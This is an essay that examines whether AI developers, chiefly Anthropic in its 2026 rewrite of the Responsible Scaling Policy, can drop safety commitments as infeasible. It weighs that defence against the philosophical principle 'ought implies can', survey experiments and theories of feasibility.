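# Infeasible AI safety commitments and the ought-implies-can defence

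## What developers promised and why some now call it infeasible

Companies that build the most capable AI systems have published promises about how they will handle the dangers of those systems. Some of these promises call for protections that no company yet knows how to provide. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, rewrote its own promises in February 2026, partly on the ground that a single company might be unable to keep them. The infeasibility defence is the claim that a developer may drop a commitment because it cannot meet it. The defence relies on an old principle of moral philosophy, "ought implies can", which holds that a person has a duty to do something only if they are able to do it. How far the principle helps a developer depends a good deal on what the developer promised.

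### Weights, thresholds and safeguards

A trained AI model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers, called model weights, that determine how it responds to a user. Someone who steals a copy of the file can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, and can train it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The developer cannot recall the stolen copy.

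A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar policies within months. By early 2026, eleven companies besides Anthropic had adopted one, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require such documents by law, though Anthropic still describes its policy as voluntary and deals with its legal duties elsewhere.

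Anthropic built the policy on if-then commitments, under which stated safeguards will be in place if a model reaches a stated capability threshold. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its protections. Safeguards are any required measures against theft, misuse or misbehaviour of the model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, committed the company to a package of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) if a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had to show that its defences would hold against persistent attempts to get weapons help from the model. It also had to protect the model's weights from theft by criminal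 hackers, terrorist groups and corporate spies, among others, but not by a state that singled the company out as a target.

Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025. They included classifiers, programs that scan users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous material. That same month, Anthropic made the standard slightly easier to meet by no longer requiring protection against theft by employees who could get access to the systems that process the model's weights. It reasoned that the weapons danger came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and much less from theft by a few insiders. Anthropic (2026), announcing its rewritten policy, judged that the ASL-3 standard had proved feasible for one company at reasonable cost.

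The dispute over feasibility concerns the next level of security, ASL-4, which would protect model weights against theft by states. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required at least this level for a model that could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic expected to need the same level for a model that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. It had not defined most of ASL-4, but promised to describe the safeguards before training or deploying any model that required them.

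### The promises at issue

Anthropic summed up its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" that could do catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". Under its detailed rules for ASL-3, if the safeguards were not ready in time, the company could use quicker interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If it could not do that, it would replace the deployed model with a weaker one or, if the shortfall was in security, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model of comparable or greater capability until the security standard was in place. Anthropic thought it would seldom need the harsher steps.

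Anthropic also took on the burden of proof. If it could not show that a model fell short of a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. An escape clause in a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival pressed ahead without equivalent ones.

The industry made the second promise at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each would publish a safety framework and state in it which risks it would consider intolerable. In the most extreme circumstances, according to the UK government's press release, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations could not keep risks below the thresholds. The companies were to set those thresholds themselves, with advice from governments where appropriate, so each has considerable discretion over them. They have less discretion over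 when the promise to stop applies. AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents, gives the full clause in its entry *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, and there the promise applies when "mitigations cannot be applied" to keep the risks down. The signatories had thus foreseen that they might be unable to apply a safeguard, and had agreed not to develop or deploy the model in that case. Anthropic counts itself among them, and wrote in version 2.2 of its policy that the policy helped to satisfy the Seoul commitments.

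### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards. It also made security against theft by states a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic now describes that level of security as roughly SL4, the fourth of five levels defined by the research institute RAND. The company kept the safeguards already in operation and promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections whatever other companies do. It also promised regular public Risk Reports and a Roadmap of non-binding safety goals.

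Anthropic still promises to delay, but in fewer cases. If it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the new threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. That duty ends when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with a comparable model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will also delay if necessary to match them. Williams and Freund say the company used to start with strong safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them if others did not keep up, but now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

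Commentators disagree about how much was lost. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, called the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause its biggest change, while others hold that the old commitment was stronger than this description suggests. The word "implied" does fit poorly with a summary that used the words "public commitment". But the escape clause had made the old promise conditional since 2024, and Williams and Freund had thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause.

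Anthropic keeps a public list of the versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers them up to July 2026.

| Version | In force from | Main changes for present purposes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Separate capability thresholds and required safeguards; broader escape clause |
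| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; two thresholds for AI research instead of one |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Fewer insiders within the scope of ASL-3 security |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite; no general commitment to pause |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold; statement that Anthropic remains free to pause where the policy does not require it |
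| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic consults on policy changes, to request outside review of Risk Reports |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold revised again; new rules on redactions and on who sees full Risk Reports |

No later revision restored the general commitment to pause. The note on version 3.1 comes closest, but it covers only the freedom to pause, which any company has without writing it down.

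Anthropic's repeated changes to its AI research threshold now have some practical importance. In version 2.2, a model crossed the upper threshold if Anthropic observed or projected two years' worth of progress in one. The company measured progress by effective compute, or computing power adjusted for better methods. It estimated that this had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so two years' growth in one would be 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve at twice the earlier pace, with automated research as a plausible cause and further acceleration likely. In November 2026 the company told the US financial regulator that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based the finding on "what we expect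 from future models" rather than on what it had observed in current ones. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had already found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models of mid-July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

The old and new tests differ enough that meeting one does not prove that the other has been met. Still, a finding of this general kind would once have committed Anthropic to security against theft by states. Under version 3.4, it commits the company to ambitious security research, closer logging and analysis of its own AI development, and several other measures, but SL4 remains a recommendation.

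### "Outright impossible"

Anthropic made the infeasibility defence in its announcement of version 3.0, writing that the stronger safeguards in its earlier policy "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action", meaning action by other companies and governments too. It cited as an example RAND's judgement that SL5, the highest of the five levels, is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from the national security community. The example fits imperfectly because the level that moved into the recommendations was SL4, although Anthropic had expected that its upper threshold for AI research might require more than ASL-4.

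Anthropic named impossibility as one of three difficulties. Another was political, because governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and action on safety had been slow. The third was that tests of dangerous capabilities no longer gave clear results. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. Two weeks before it rewrote the policy, Anthropic had reported the same problem with AI research, where "confidently ruling out" a threshold was becoming harder with each model. The company considered defining the higher safety levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

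The defence is worded inconsistently. In the same announcement, Anthropic says the higher requirements "might prove outright impossible" and also calls them "very hard to meet unilaterally". In the policy, it writes of its industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", mainly because a responsible company that paused alone might leave the world less safe. That is a reason for not wanting to make the commitment, and it would apply even if the safeguards were achievable. The company's accounts of its earlier expectations are also hard to reconcile. In May 2025 it described its required safeguards as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning", but in February 2026 it said it had recognised from the start that some of the later ones would probably be difficult or impossible for one company.

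By November 2026, the word "infeasible" was being applied to halting AI development as well as to the safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible, and added that the company would stop if it ceased to believe it could be done safely. These are mostly arguments that a halt would be undesirable. A limited delay by one company is plainly feasible, because Amodei announced one in the same essay. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, by Mathur, reports that Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen the protection of its weights and the model's alignment with human values.

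Williams and Freund were hostile to the rewrite at first but came to accept it because they thought honesty about constraints was better than keeping "commitments that won't be followed in practice". Their phrase describes commitments that developers won't follow, but the principle that ought implies can applies only to commitments they can't follow.

Anthropic's promise and the Seoul promise were both safeguard-or-stop commitments, in which a company promises not to build a certain model without a certain safeguard. The company can keep such a promise either by having the safeguard or by not building the model. If Anthropic is right that the safeguard is infeasible, does that release the developer from its promise or oblige it to stop?

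## What "ought implies can" says, and whether it is true

Philosophers usually state the principle as the claim that if a person ought to do something, then that person can do it. The infeasibility defence uses the contrapositive, which is logically equivalent and says that if a person cannot do something, then it is not the case that the person ought to do it. This establishes only that the person has no duty to do that particular thing. The person may still have a duty to do something else, and may have been wrong to get into a position where they could not do it.

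Philosophers associate the principle with Immanuel Kant, although Buckwalter and Turri (2015), in *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, trace support for it back to Cicero. They quote Kant's remark that "Duty commands nothing but what we can do". Scholars disagree about how firmly Kant held the principle, and he also argued from duty to ability, reasoning that a person who is aware of being bound by the moral law can conclude that he is free to obey it. Sargentis (2022), in *Obligation, Ability and the Deduction of Freedom*, treats "you can because you ought" as a separate principle with a central role in Kant's justification of morality. A developer that pleads infeasibility reasons the other way, starting out sure of its inability and inferring that it has no duty. Which inference is better depends on whether the evidence for the duty is stronger than the evidence for the inability.

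### Whose ability, and when

*I Ought, Therefore I Can* (Vranas 2007) defends a precise version of "ought implies can", on which it is conceptually necessary that a person who has an obligation at a given time also has, at that time, the ability and the opportunity to fulfil it. Ability covers skill, physical capacity and knowledge, and opportunity means being in a situation where the person can use them. A good chess player has the ability to beat a particular opponent, but she lacks the opportunity if he refuses to play.

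Vranas defines inability narrowly. A man who cannot bring himself to reach into a cesspool for his wallet is still able to do it, because nothing is wrong with his arm. A person can also be able to do something that would kill her, even though it would be unreasonable to expect it of her. Ability doesn't require likely success either, since a player who usually loses to an opponent may still be able to beat him. By this standard, much of what people ordinarily call impossible is possible, so they cannot use "ought implies can" to excuse not doing it.

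The ability has to belong to whoever has the duty. If a man promises to mend a roof himself but does not know how, the existence of roofers does not make him able to do it. If he promised only to get the roof mended, and he can afford a roofer, he can keep his promise.

Vranas always compares duty and ability at the same moment. Suppose a woman has an evening appointment in another city and misses her noon flight, so that she can no longer get there in time. On his version, she had a duty in the morning to keep the appointment but no longer has one in the afternoon. He also counts long courses of action as actions, so a person may be able now to do something that will take years.

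Vranas uses "ought" to mean an objective obligation, one that depends on the facts and not on what the person believes about them. Cohen (2017), in *An Analysis of Recent Empirical Data on 'Ought' Implies 'Can'*, gives the example of a man who has an objective duty not to press a lift button because, unknown to him, it will set off a deadly explosion. If an obligation instead depends on a person's evidence, someone who reasonably but wrongly believes he can do something may have a duty to do it that he cannot fulfil. Vranas also includes obligations that weightier considerations override, whereas Cohen states the principle for what a person ought to do all things considered.

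Even if the principle is true, it may put few limits on our moral obligations. Stern (2004), in *Does 'Ought' Imply 'Can'? And Did Kant Think It Does?*, argues that the usual arguments for the principle are too weak to justify adjusting our account of right and wrong to fit what people can do.

### The case for the principle

Vranas argues for the principle in three steps:

1. If a person has an obligation to do something, the person has a reason to do it.
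2. If a person has a reason to do something, doing it is one of the person's potential actions.
3. If doing something is one of a person's potential actions, the person can do it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and most of the argument is hard to dispute. Obligations do seem to come with reasons. The claim about potential actions is true by definition, because Vranas uses the term for whatever a person can do. Lifting a truck with bare hands, for example, is imaginable but is not a potential action for anyone. The argument therefore depends on the claim that people have reasons only for things they can do. Vranas considers this claim almost a tautology but concedes that it may be more controversial than the principle he wants to prove.

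A critic might say that people have a reason to do whatever would be good for them, so that a smoker who cannot quit still has a reason to quit. Vranas replies that a mother would then have a reason to run faster than light if that would save her baby from a train, and that a person under nuclear attack would have a reason to make the missile vanish by waving at it. These absurd results count heavily against a theory on which any good outcome supplies a reason. They count less against a critic who holds only that a man who promised to meet a friend still has his reason to be there after making himself late. The argument is unlikely to persuade such a critic, because the claim about reasons rules out that view from the start.

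Many people find the principle attractive for the simpler reason that duties are supposed to guide conduct, and it seems pointless to direct someone to do what he cannot do. Vranas opens his paper with a dialogue in which a student has gone to the cinema instead of writing an essay and has nothing to hand in three minutes before the deadline. The student objects that a duty to hand in the essay is useless as advice. The professor answers that the advice was very useful the night before.

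### The man who went to a film

The best-known counterexample comes from a 1984 article by the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. Adams promises to meet his friend Brown at six o'clock. At five he goes to a film because he wants to see it, knowing that he will then be unable to reach Brown in time. If ought implies can, Adams's duty to meet Brown at six ends once it is too late to get there. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks this is plainly wrong. He argues that Adams still ought to meet Brown, because people cannot escape an obligation by choosing to make themselves unable to fulfil it.

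Michael Stocker had already attacked the principle in 1971. He later wrote that it would be "at best a bad joke" for someone who had squandered his money to suggest that he no longer ought to repay his debts.

Sinnott-Armstrong also had to explain why the principle seems so obvious. He held that "ought" only conversationally implies "can". A speaker who says "some of the guests have left" usually leads her hearers to think that some are still there, although her statement would be true if everyone had gone. Similarly, people often say "you ought to" to give advice, and sensible people don't advise the impossible, so hearers assume the act is possible. That suggestion disappears when the speaker is complaining, as when Brown tells Adams that he ought to be there, knowing that Adams cannot be. *'Ought Implies Can': Not So Pragmatic After All* argues in reply that the link between the two words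 fails the tests philosophers use to identify conversational implications.

Vranas answers this kind of case with the example of a bridegroom who is due to marry in Boston at nine but boards a plane to Seattle at half past eight. At 8:57 the bride may well say, "You ought to be here by nine!" But she could equally say "You ought to be here!" at 9:01, when everyone agrees that he can no longer have a duty to arrive by nine. Vranas takes her to be blaming him, or saying what would have been fitting, rather than stating a duty he still has. If he asks what he should do now, she will tell him to come back as soon as he can, and telling him to come back by nine would be odd.

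On Vranas's account, the bridegroom did wrong at half past eight because he still had a duty to be at the wedding, and therefore a duty to avoid anything that would make him miss it. He remains to blame for boarding the plane even if the bride calls off the wedding a minute later. Adams also did wrong when he went into the cinema. Vranas denies that people escape responsibility when a duty ends, because new duties to apologise or make amends usually replace it. He adds that critics must also accept that people can end their obligations by behaving badly. For example, a student who murders her professor no longer has a duty to hand in an essay to him.

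Another of Vranas's examples supports the claim that the old duty lapses before the deadline. You have promised to return a friend's rare book by nine this morning, but yesterday you lost it in a distant country. At half past eight you get the chance to buy the only other copy, which you can easily afford and your friend would be almost as happy to have. You clearly ought to buy it and give it to her by nine. Yet you do not have a duty to give her both copies by nine, so the duty to return the original must already have lapsed. The example is persuasive, but it depends on an adequate substitute being available, and Vranas accepts that the duty may survive in other cases.

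Both sides can agree that Adams behaved badly and owes Brown an apology, and that by one minute past six he no longer has a duty to be there by six. They disagree only about whether he had that duty between five and six, while he was watching the film.

Peter Graham's 2011 objection concerns people who cannot stop themselves from doing harm, even if they did not cause their own inability. In his example, a surgeon has an irresistible compulsion to kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. It seems permissible for a bystander to stop the surgeon by force, even though more people will die as a result. Graham thinks the best explanation is that the surgeon ought not to kill the patient, despite being unable to refrain. A defender of "ought implies can" can reply that the patient's right not to be killed is enough to justify the force, just as it would be if the danger came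 from a machine. Vranas takes a similar view of an imaginary pyromaniac who has uncontrollable fits of fire-setting when she smells a certain perfume. During a fit, he says, she resembles a malfunctioning robot, and the concept of obligation does not apply to her, though it would still make sense to take away her matches.

A more abstract objection relies on the doctrine that no moral conclusion follows from purely factual premises. If "ought implies can" is a conceptual truth, then the fact that someone cannot do something seems to prove that they have no obligation to do it, which is a moral conclusion. Vranas points out that the same reasoning would defeat the much weaker claim that nobody has a duty to do what is logically impossible, which even most critics of the principle accept.

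None of these arguments settles the matter. Bradley (2024) suggests that both sides can be accommodated if the meaning of "ought" shifts with context. On this view, the bride could be right when she complains that the man ought to be in Boston, and he could be right when, working out what to do next, he says that getting there by nine is no longer an option.

### What ordinary people say

Vranas and many other defenders hold that the concepts involved make the principle true. Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'*, propose a test for such claims. If "bachelor" entails "male", then competent speakers who know that Pat is not male should deny that Pat is a bachelor. Likewise, competent speakers who know that someone cannot do something should deny that he ought to do it.

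Buckwalter and Turri reported eight experiments on American adults recruited online, with about forty people for each version of a story. In the first experiment, 80 people read that Walter had promised to collect Brown from the airport. On the day, either a serious car accident or clinical depression made him unable to go. Participants chose one of four statements about whether Walter was obligated to go and whether he was able to. Among those who read about the accident, 80% chose the statement that he was obligated but unable, as did 88% of those who read about the depression. The pattern held when the experimenters asked about "duty" or "ought" instead. Even when no human being could have swum fast enough to save a drowning girl, 95% of participants said that the man on the bank ought to save her.

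Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017), in *Does ought imply can?*, suspected that people were choosing the best summary of the story. Walter is obligated at the beginning and unable at the end, and "obligated, but not able" gives both in the right order. They gave 123 people the accident story with different sets of answers. With the original wording, 88% chose "obligated, but not able". This fell to 47.5% when the same options put the inability first. When the options were that Walter was obligated "even if" he was unable and that he was not obligated "because" he was unable, only 5% chose the statement that kept the obligation. In a second study, they asked 31 people who had chosen "obligated, but not able" whether they meant that Walter was still obligated after the accident, and 23 said no.

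They then repeated four of the earlier scenarios with clearer instructions, asking whether the person was still obligated "under these circumstances". The results almost reversed. The table covers the versions with a physical inability and gives the share of participants who said that the person had the duty anyway.

| Story | Buckwalter and Turri | Kurthy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Walter promises to collect Brown, then has a car accident | 80% | 1% (1 of 127) |
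| A paralysed safety worker sees broken glass in a playground | 88% ("duty"), 98% ("ought") | 14% (12 of 86) |
| A lifeguard can reach only one of two drowning swimmers | 93% | 21% (9 of 42) |
| A man suddenly paralysed sees a girl drowning | 88% | 27% (11 of 41) |

Kurthy and colleagues tested whether the new wording had pushed people the other way by removing "because" and "even if" from some of the questionnaires in the playground study. The share who denied the duty hardly changed, at 84% without those words and 88% with them. Many of the people who still affirmed a duty had a different one in mind, such as a duty to warn the children or to try to save both swimmers.

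In all these stories the person is blameless. The experiments closest to the film example are in *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions* (Chituc, Henne and colleagues, 2016). In the first experiment, Adams promises to meet Brown for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away. In one version his car breaks down on the way. In the other he decides he doesn't want to go and stays at home until 11:45. Every participant read both versions and rated, on a scale from −50 to 50, their agreement that at 11:45 it was "still true" that Adams ought to meet Brown at noon. 68% disagreed when the car had broken down, and 60% agreed when Adams had stayed at home on purpose.

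In a second experiment, with 195 participants and another broken-down car, judgements about what Adams ought to do correlated with judgements of blame but not significantly with judgements of ability. Henne and colleagues conclude that the principle is not a conceptual truth, and suggest that philosophers have confused duty with blame. However, the correlations are not very stable. When Kurthy and colleagues reanalysed the third experiment using only participants who agreed that the act was impossible, they found a link between judgements of ability and duty.

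Michael Hannon later repeated the case in which Adams stays at home. According to Cohen, 70% of participants this time agreed that Adams still ought to meet Brown at noon. When Hannon asked what they meant, 58% of those who agreed chose the explanation that Adams ought to have met Brown, because he should have left earlier. So at most about 30% of all participants thought that Adams had a duty at 11:45 to do something he could no longer do.

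The survey evidence favours the principle fairly clearly when the person is not at fault, and is mixed when he is. Surveys bear on whether the principle is part of the ordinary concept of duty, and the high figures in the Adams experiments make it hard to claim that it obviously is. But surveys cannot show whether Adams really has a duty, because the majority may be mistaken. Vranas can also reply that recognising a conceptual truth may take more thought than a two-minute online questionnaire allows. Defenders might say that the principle holds only for a refined philosophical sense of "ought", but Henne and colleagues object that it would then have little bearing on the moral questions that ordinary people ask. That would be a serious problem for a developer, since it offers the infeasibility defence to the public.

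### Duty, blame and breach

When someone says "I couldn't help it", he may be denying that he had a duty to act, that he is to blame, or that he broke his word. An example that Vranas discusses helps to separate these claims. A debtor has promised to repay a bank by nine in the morning, but a robber takes the money at ten to nine. If "ought" implies "can", she no longer has a duty to pay by nine. She is also not to blame, because the robbery was not her fault. But her promise is still broken, because the bank has not been paid by nine. If she had gambled the money away, the principle would still remove her duty to pay by nine, but she would be to blame.

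The principle therefore settles whether someone is to blame only when combined with a further claim. One such claim is that people are never to blame for failing to do what they could not do, but the case of the bridegroom who flew to Seattle is a good reason to doubt it. Inability usually excuses people when they are not responsible for it. People also seem to distinguish duty from blame. When Buckwalter and Turri gave 79 people the story of Walter's accident, 85% of those asked about duty said that he was obligated though unable, while 97% of those asked about blame said that he was not to blame. The 85% is probably too high, given the problems with the wording. The 97% is consistent with the low blame ratings that Kurthy and colleagues found.

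Whether someone has broken a promise depends on what he promised and what then happened. If Adams told Brown he would come if he could, and his car broke down, he kept his word, but if he simply said he would be there at six, he broke it by not being there, whatever the reason. Vranas allows that an obligation can lapse unfulfilled without anyone violating it, and that this can create new obligations, such as a duty to explain. The debtor still has to repay the bank as soon as she can.

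If Anthropic cannot protect its model weights from the most capable states, "ought implies can" would remove any duty to provide that protection now. It would not show that the company was blameless in promising the protection, or that a company that went ahead without it had kept its word. It also would not remove a duty to refrain from building the model, since a developer can choose not to build it.

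## What it means to say that a developer cannot do something

People call something "infeasible" both when it would break the laws of physics and when they would rather not do it. "Ought implies can" removes a duty only if someone is unable to act, so a developer that relies on the principle has to say which kind of infeasibility it means. People use the word for at least seven different claims, which are listed here from the strongest to the weakest.

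| What "infeasible" may mean | Definition | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible in principle | Logic or the laws of nature rule it out for everyone, for ever | Being in Paris and Tokyo at the same moment |
| Impossible with present technology | Nobody has the means yet, though somebody may have them one day | A heart transplant in 1900 |
| Possible, but not by the date needed | The person could do it with more time | Building a house by Friday |
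| Possible only with help | The person cannot do it unless others act too; for a developer, these are governments or rivals | One householder closing a street to traffic |
| Possible only by slowing or stopping | The person must delay or give up another activity; for a developer, this is building AI | A driver who can read a map safely only by pulling over |
| Possible but very costly | The person has the power to do it, at a high price | Selling a house to repay a debt |
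| Possible but unwanted | The person could do it at a bearable price and prefers not to | Getting up at five to go running |

A developer can face several obstacles to the same safeguard. For example, protecting model weights from the most capable states might take years, need a government's help and cost a great deal.

### Hard and soft constraints

Political philosophers have studied feasibility closely, because critics so often dismiss proposals as unrealistic. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Political Feasibility*, call a state of affairs feasible, roughly, if "it is one we could actually bring about". They propose one test that rules options out and another that compares them. Lawford-Smith, in *Understanding Political Feasibility* (2013), puts both in terms of probability. An outcome O passes the yes-or-no test if some agent has an available action A for which

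P(O | A) > 0,

that is, if the action would give the outcome any chance at all. The degree of feasibility is P(O | A*), where A* is the available action that gives the outcome its best chance.

Hard constraints, such as the laws of nature, reduce the probability to zero. Soft constraints, such as economic conditions, political institutions and culture, only lower it. Both formulas assume that the agent takes the action. Suppose a company's best security plan would have a one-in-five chance of keeping its weights from a hostile state. Protecting the weights then has a feasibility of 0.2 for the company, even if its directors are certain to reject the plan. Lawford-Smith leaves out the agent's own motivation because people could otherwise escape their duties by being unwilling to perform them. She counts other people's motivation as a soft constraint on what the agent can achieve.

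Some hard constraints are temporary. A builder can hire only so many workers and raise only so much money this year, but may manage more next year. Missing technology and a deadline that is too close are also temporary constraints. While they last, a developer really cannot provide the safeguard, so a claim of infeasibility needs a date. Lawford-Smith points out that she cannot speak Portuguese but can enrol in a class now and speak it later. Similarly, a developer that cannot provide a safeguard this year may be able to start work on it today, and may have a duty to do so.

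Accounts of what someone "can" do differ on how likely success has to be. Lawford-Smith's yes-or-no test is very easy to pass, which is why she thinks degrees of feasibility are more useful. Estlund (2011) sets a higher standard in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, where a person can do something if she would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up. By this standard, nobody is able to draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack, though anyone might do it by luck. The company with the one-in-five plan therefore passes Lawford-Smith's test for being able to protect its weights but fails Estlund's. Estlund's standard seems better for safety promises, because a developer that promises to protect its weights is promising reliable protection, and the mere possibility that the thieves will fail does not make protection reliable.

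A developer that needs help is harder to classify. Lawford-Smith imagines a vineyard whose grapes will soon go bad. One person working alone cannot pick them all, but a fruit-pickers' union can. It is feasible that the grapes get picked, but not feasible for the lone picker to pick them all. Similarly, with help from intelligence agencies, it may be feasible that a company's model weights become safe from the most capable states, even if the company could not secure them alone. The company is unable to provide this protection if it has asked for help and the government has refused, but if it has never asked, it has not yet shown that it is unable. In both cases it can still ask, so "ought implies can" cannot remove a duty to ask.

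### Stopping, cost and competing aims

A developer that can implement a safeguard only by slowing down can still implement it. Similarly, a driver who refuses to pull over is still able to read the map safely, because he could pull over. The philosopher David Wiens has raised an objection that might seem to help the developer. He argues that because resources are finite, two outcomes may each be achievable alone but not together, and that we should not then call them feasible. A company could likewise say that it cannot both finish its security work in time and keep up with its rivals.

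Silva (2019) argues in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* that we should first assess the feasibility of each outcome separately. Someone who wonders whether he can bake a chocolate cake on Sunday need not ask whether he could also make all his other favourite dishes that day. Deciding which outcomes to combine comes later and depends on morality and prudence as well as feasibility. A company may well be right that it cannot both maintain a safeguard and pursue another goal, but it still has to argue that the safeguard is the one to give up.

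Expense or risk does not make an action impossible either. Lawford-Smith says that if the nearest fruit-pickers live several countries away, flying them in is feasible even if it is not worth the money. Silva gives the example of an American senator who would probably lose her seat if she voted for a healthcare bill. She can still cast the vote, though the risk may affect whether she should.

A developer that is able to adopt a safeguard could still claim that it is too burdensome to be required. This is a claim about what is reasonable, so "ought implies can" does not support it. Many philosophers think that there are limits to how much morality can demand of people, and Estlund accepts for the sake of argument that a requirement fails if it is unreasonably demanding. But the claim suits companies less well than people. *How Much Can We Ask of Collective Agents?* (2020) argues that the obligations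 of states, businesses and non-profits are never overdemanding, and that complaints that they are too demanding are really about inability or burdens on third parties. If that is right, a developer that objects to the burden of a safeguard has to say who else would bear it, such as staff who would lose their jobs or patients who would wait longer for a treatment.

### "Won't" and "can't"

Some people cannot bring themselves to do what they should. Estlund discusses a man called Bill who dumps his household rubbish by the roadside. Bill's problem is deep selfishness, not a phobia or compulsion. He wishes he had more willpower, but he cannot bring himself to take the rubbish to the dump. Estlund says it would be silly for Bill to claim that he therefore has no duty to stop dumping. Bill would succeed if he tried and did not give up, so he can stop, even if he cannot bring himself to.

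Estlund adds that it makes no difference how common the failing is. If Nina, then Kim, and eventually the whole human race offered Bill's excuse, each of them would deserve the same answer. A developer sometimes defends its refusal to pause by saying that no company in its position would pause. By Estlund's reasoning, this shows only that other companies would fail in the same duty, if they have it. The point might still support an argument about consequences, since a company that paused alone might achieve little.

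Nicholas Southwood argues that Estlund's objection to treating human nature as a limit on duty fails, though in a way that suggests a better objection. Wiens disputes Estlund's claim that a person who cannot bring herself to do something may still be able to do it, and Estlund defends the claim in *Reply to Wiens* (2015). Estlund also leaves open whether addictions and phobias remove a duty. A developer has little to gain from these disputes, because a profitable company's reluctance to give up revenue looks much more like Bill's selfishness than like a phobia.

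### Professor Procrastinate

A company might admit that it could pause, predict that it never would, and conclude that it should not promise to. In 1986 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed a similar case, in which Professor Procrastinate must decide whether to accept a journal's invitation to review a book. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review, which he is able to do. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it. If he declines, someone less suitable will write it.

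The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) sets out the two main answers. Possibilists say he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. Actualists say he should decline, because what he ought to do depends on what would actually happen if he did it.

Both answers have awkward consequences. Possibilism implies that Procrastinate ought to accept the review, even if the results of his not writing it would be terrible. Actualism implies that if a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, he ought to kill one today, even though he could kill nobody on either day.

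Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, so they hold that Procrastinate ought to decline, because he would not write the review if he accepted. But they also hold that he ought to accept and write it. These duties seem to conflict, since he cannot both decline and accept. Jackson and Pargetter answer that a duty to do two things together does not imply a duty to do each separately. Estlund, who agrees, compares this to steak sauce, which is good to have with steak but not necessarily without it. Jackson and Pargetter also argue, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), that Procrastinate can do everything he ought. If he accepted and then wrote the review, it would be false that accepting leads to no review, so he would have had no duty to decline.

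A company deciding what to put in its safety framework has similar options. The best is to promise to stop if a safeguard is missing, and to keep that promise. The worst is to make the promise, win public trust with it, and carry on regardless. A modest policy that the company will follow falls in between. If the company is sure that it would never pause, actualism implies that it should choose the modest policy. This is probably the best philosophical support for Williams and Freund's view that honesty is better than commitments a developer will not follow.

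The argument does not show that the company had no duty to pause. On Jackson and Pargetter's version, the company ought to promise less only because it is going to do something wrong. In *Precis of Utopophobia*, Estlund calls such requirements "concessive". Procrastinate's duty to decline disappears if he accepts and writes, but his duty to accept and write remains whatever he does. A company that relies on this argument is therefore admitting a fault rather than pleading inability. The argument also applies most directly before the company makes a promise. Once Procrastinate has accepted, his laziness is no reason to think he is free not to write.

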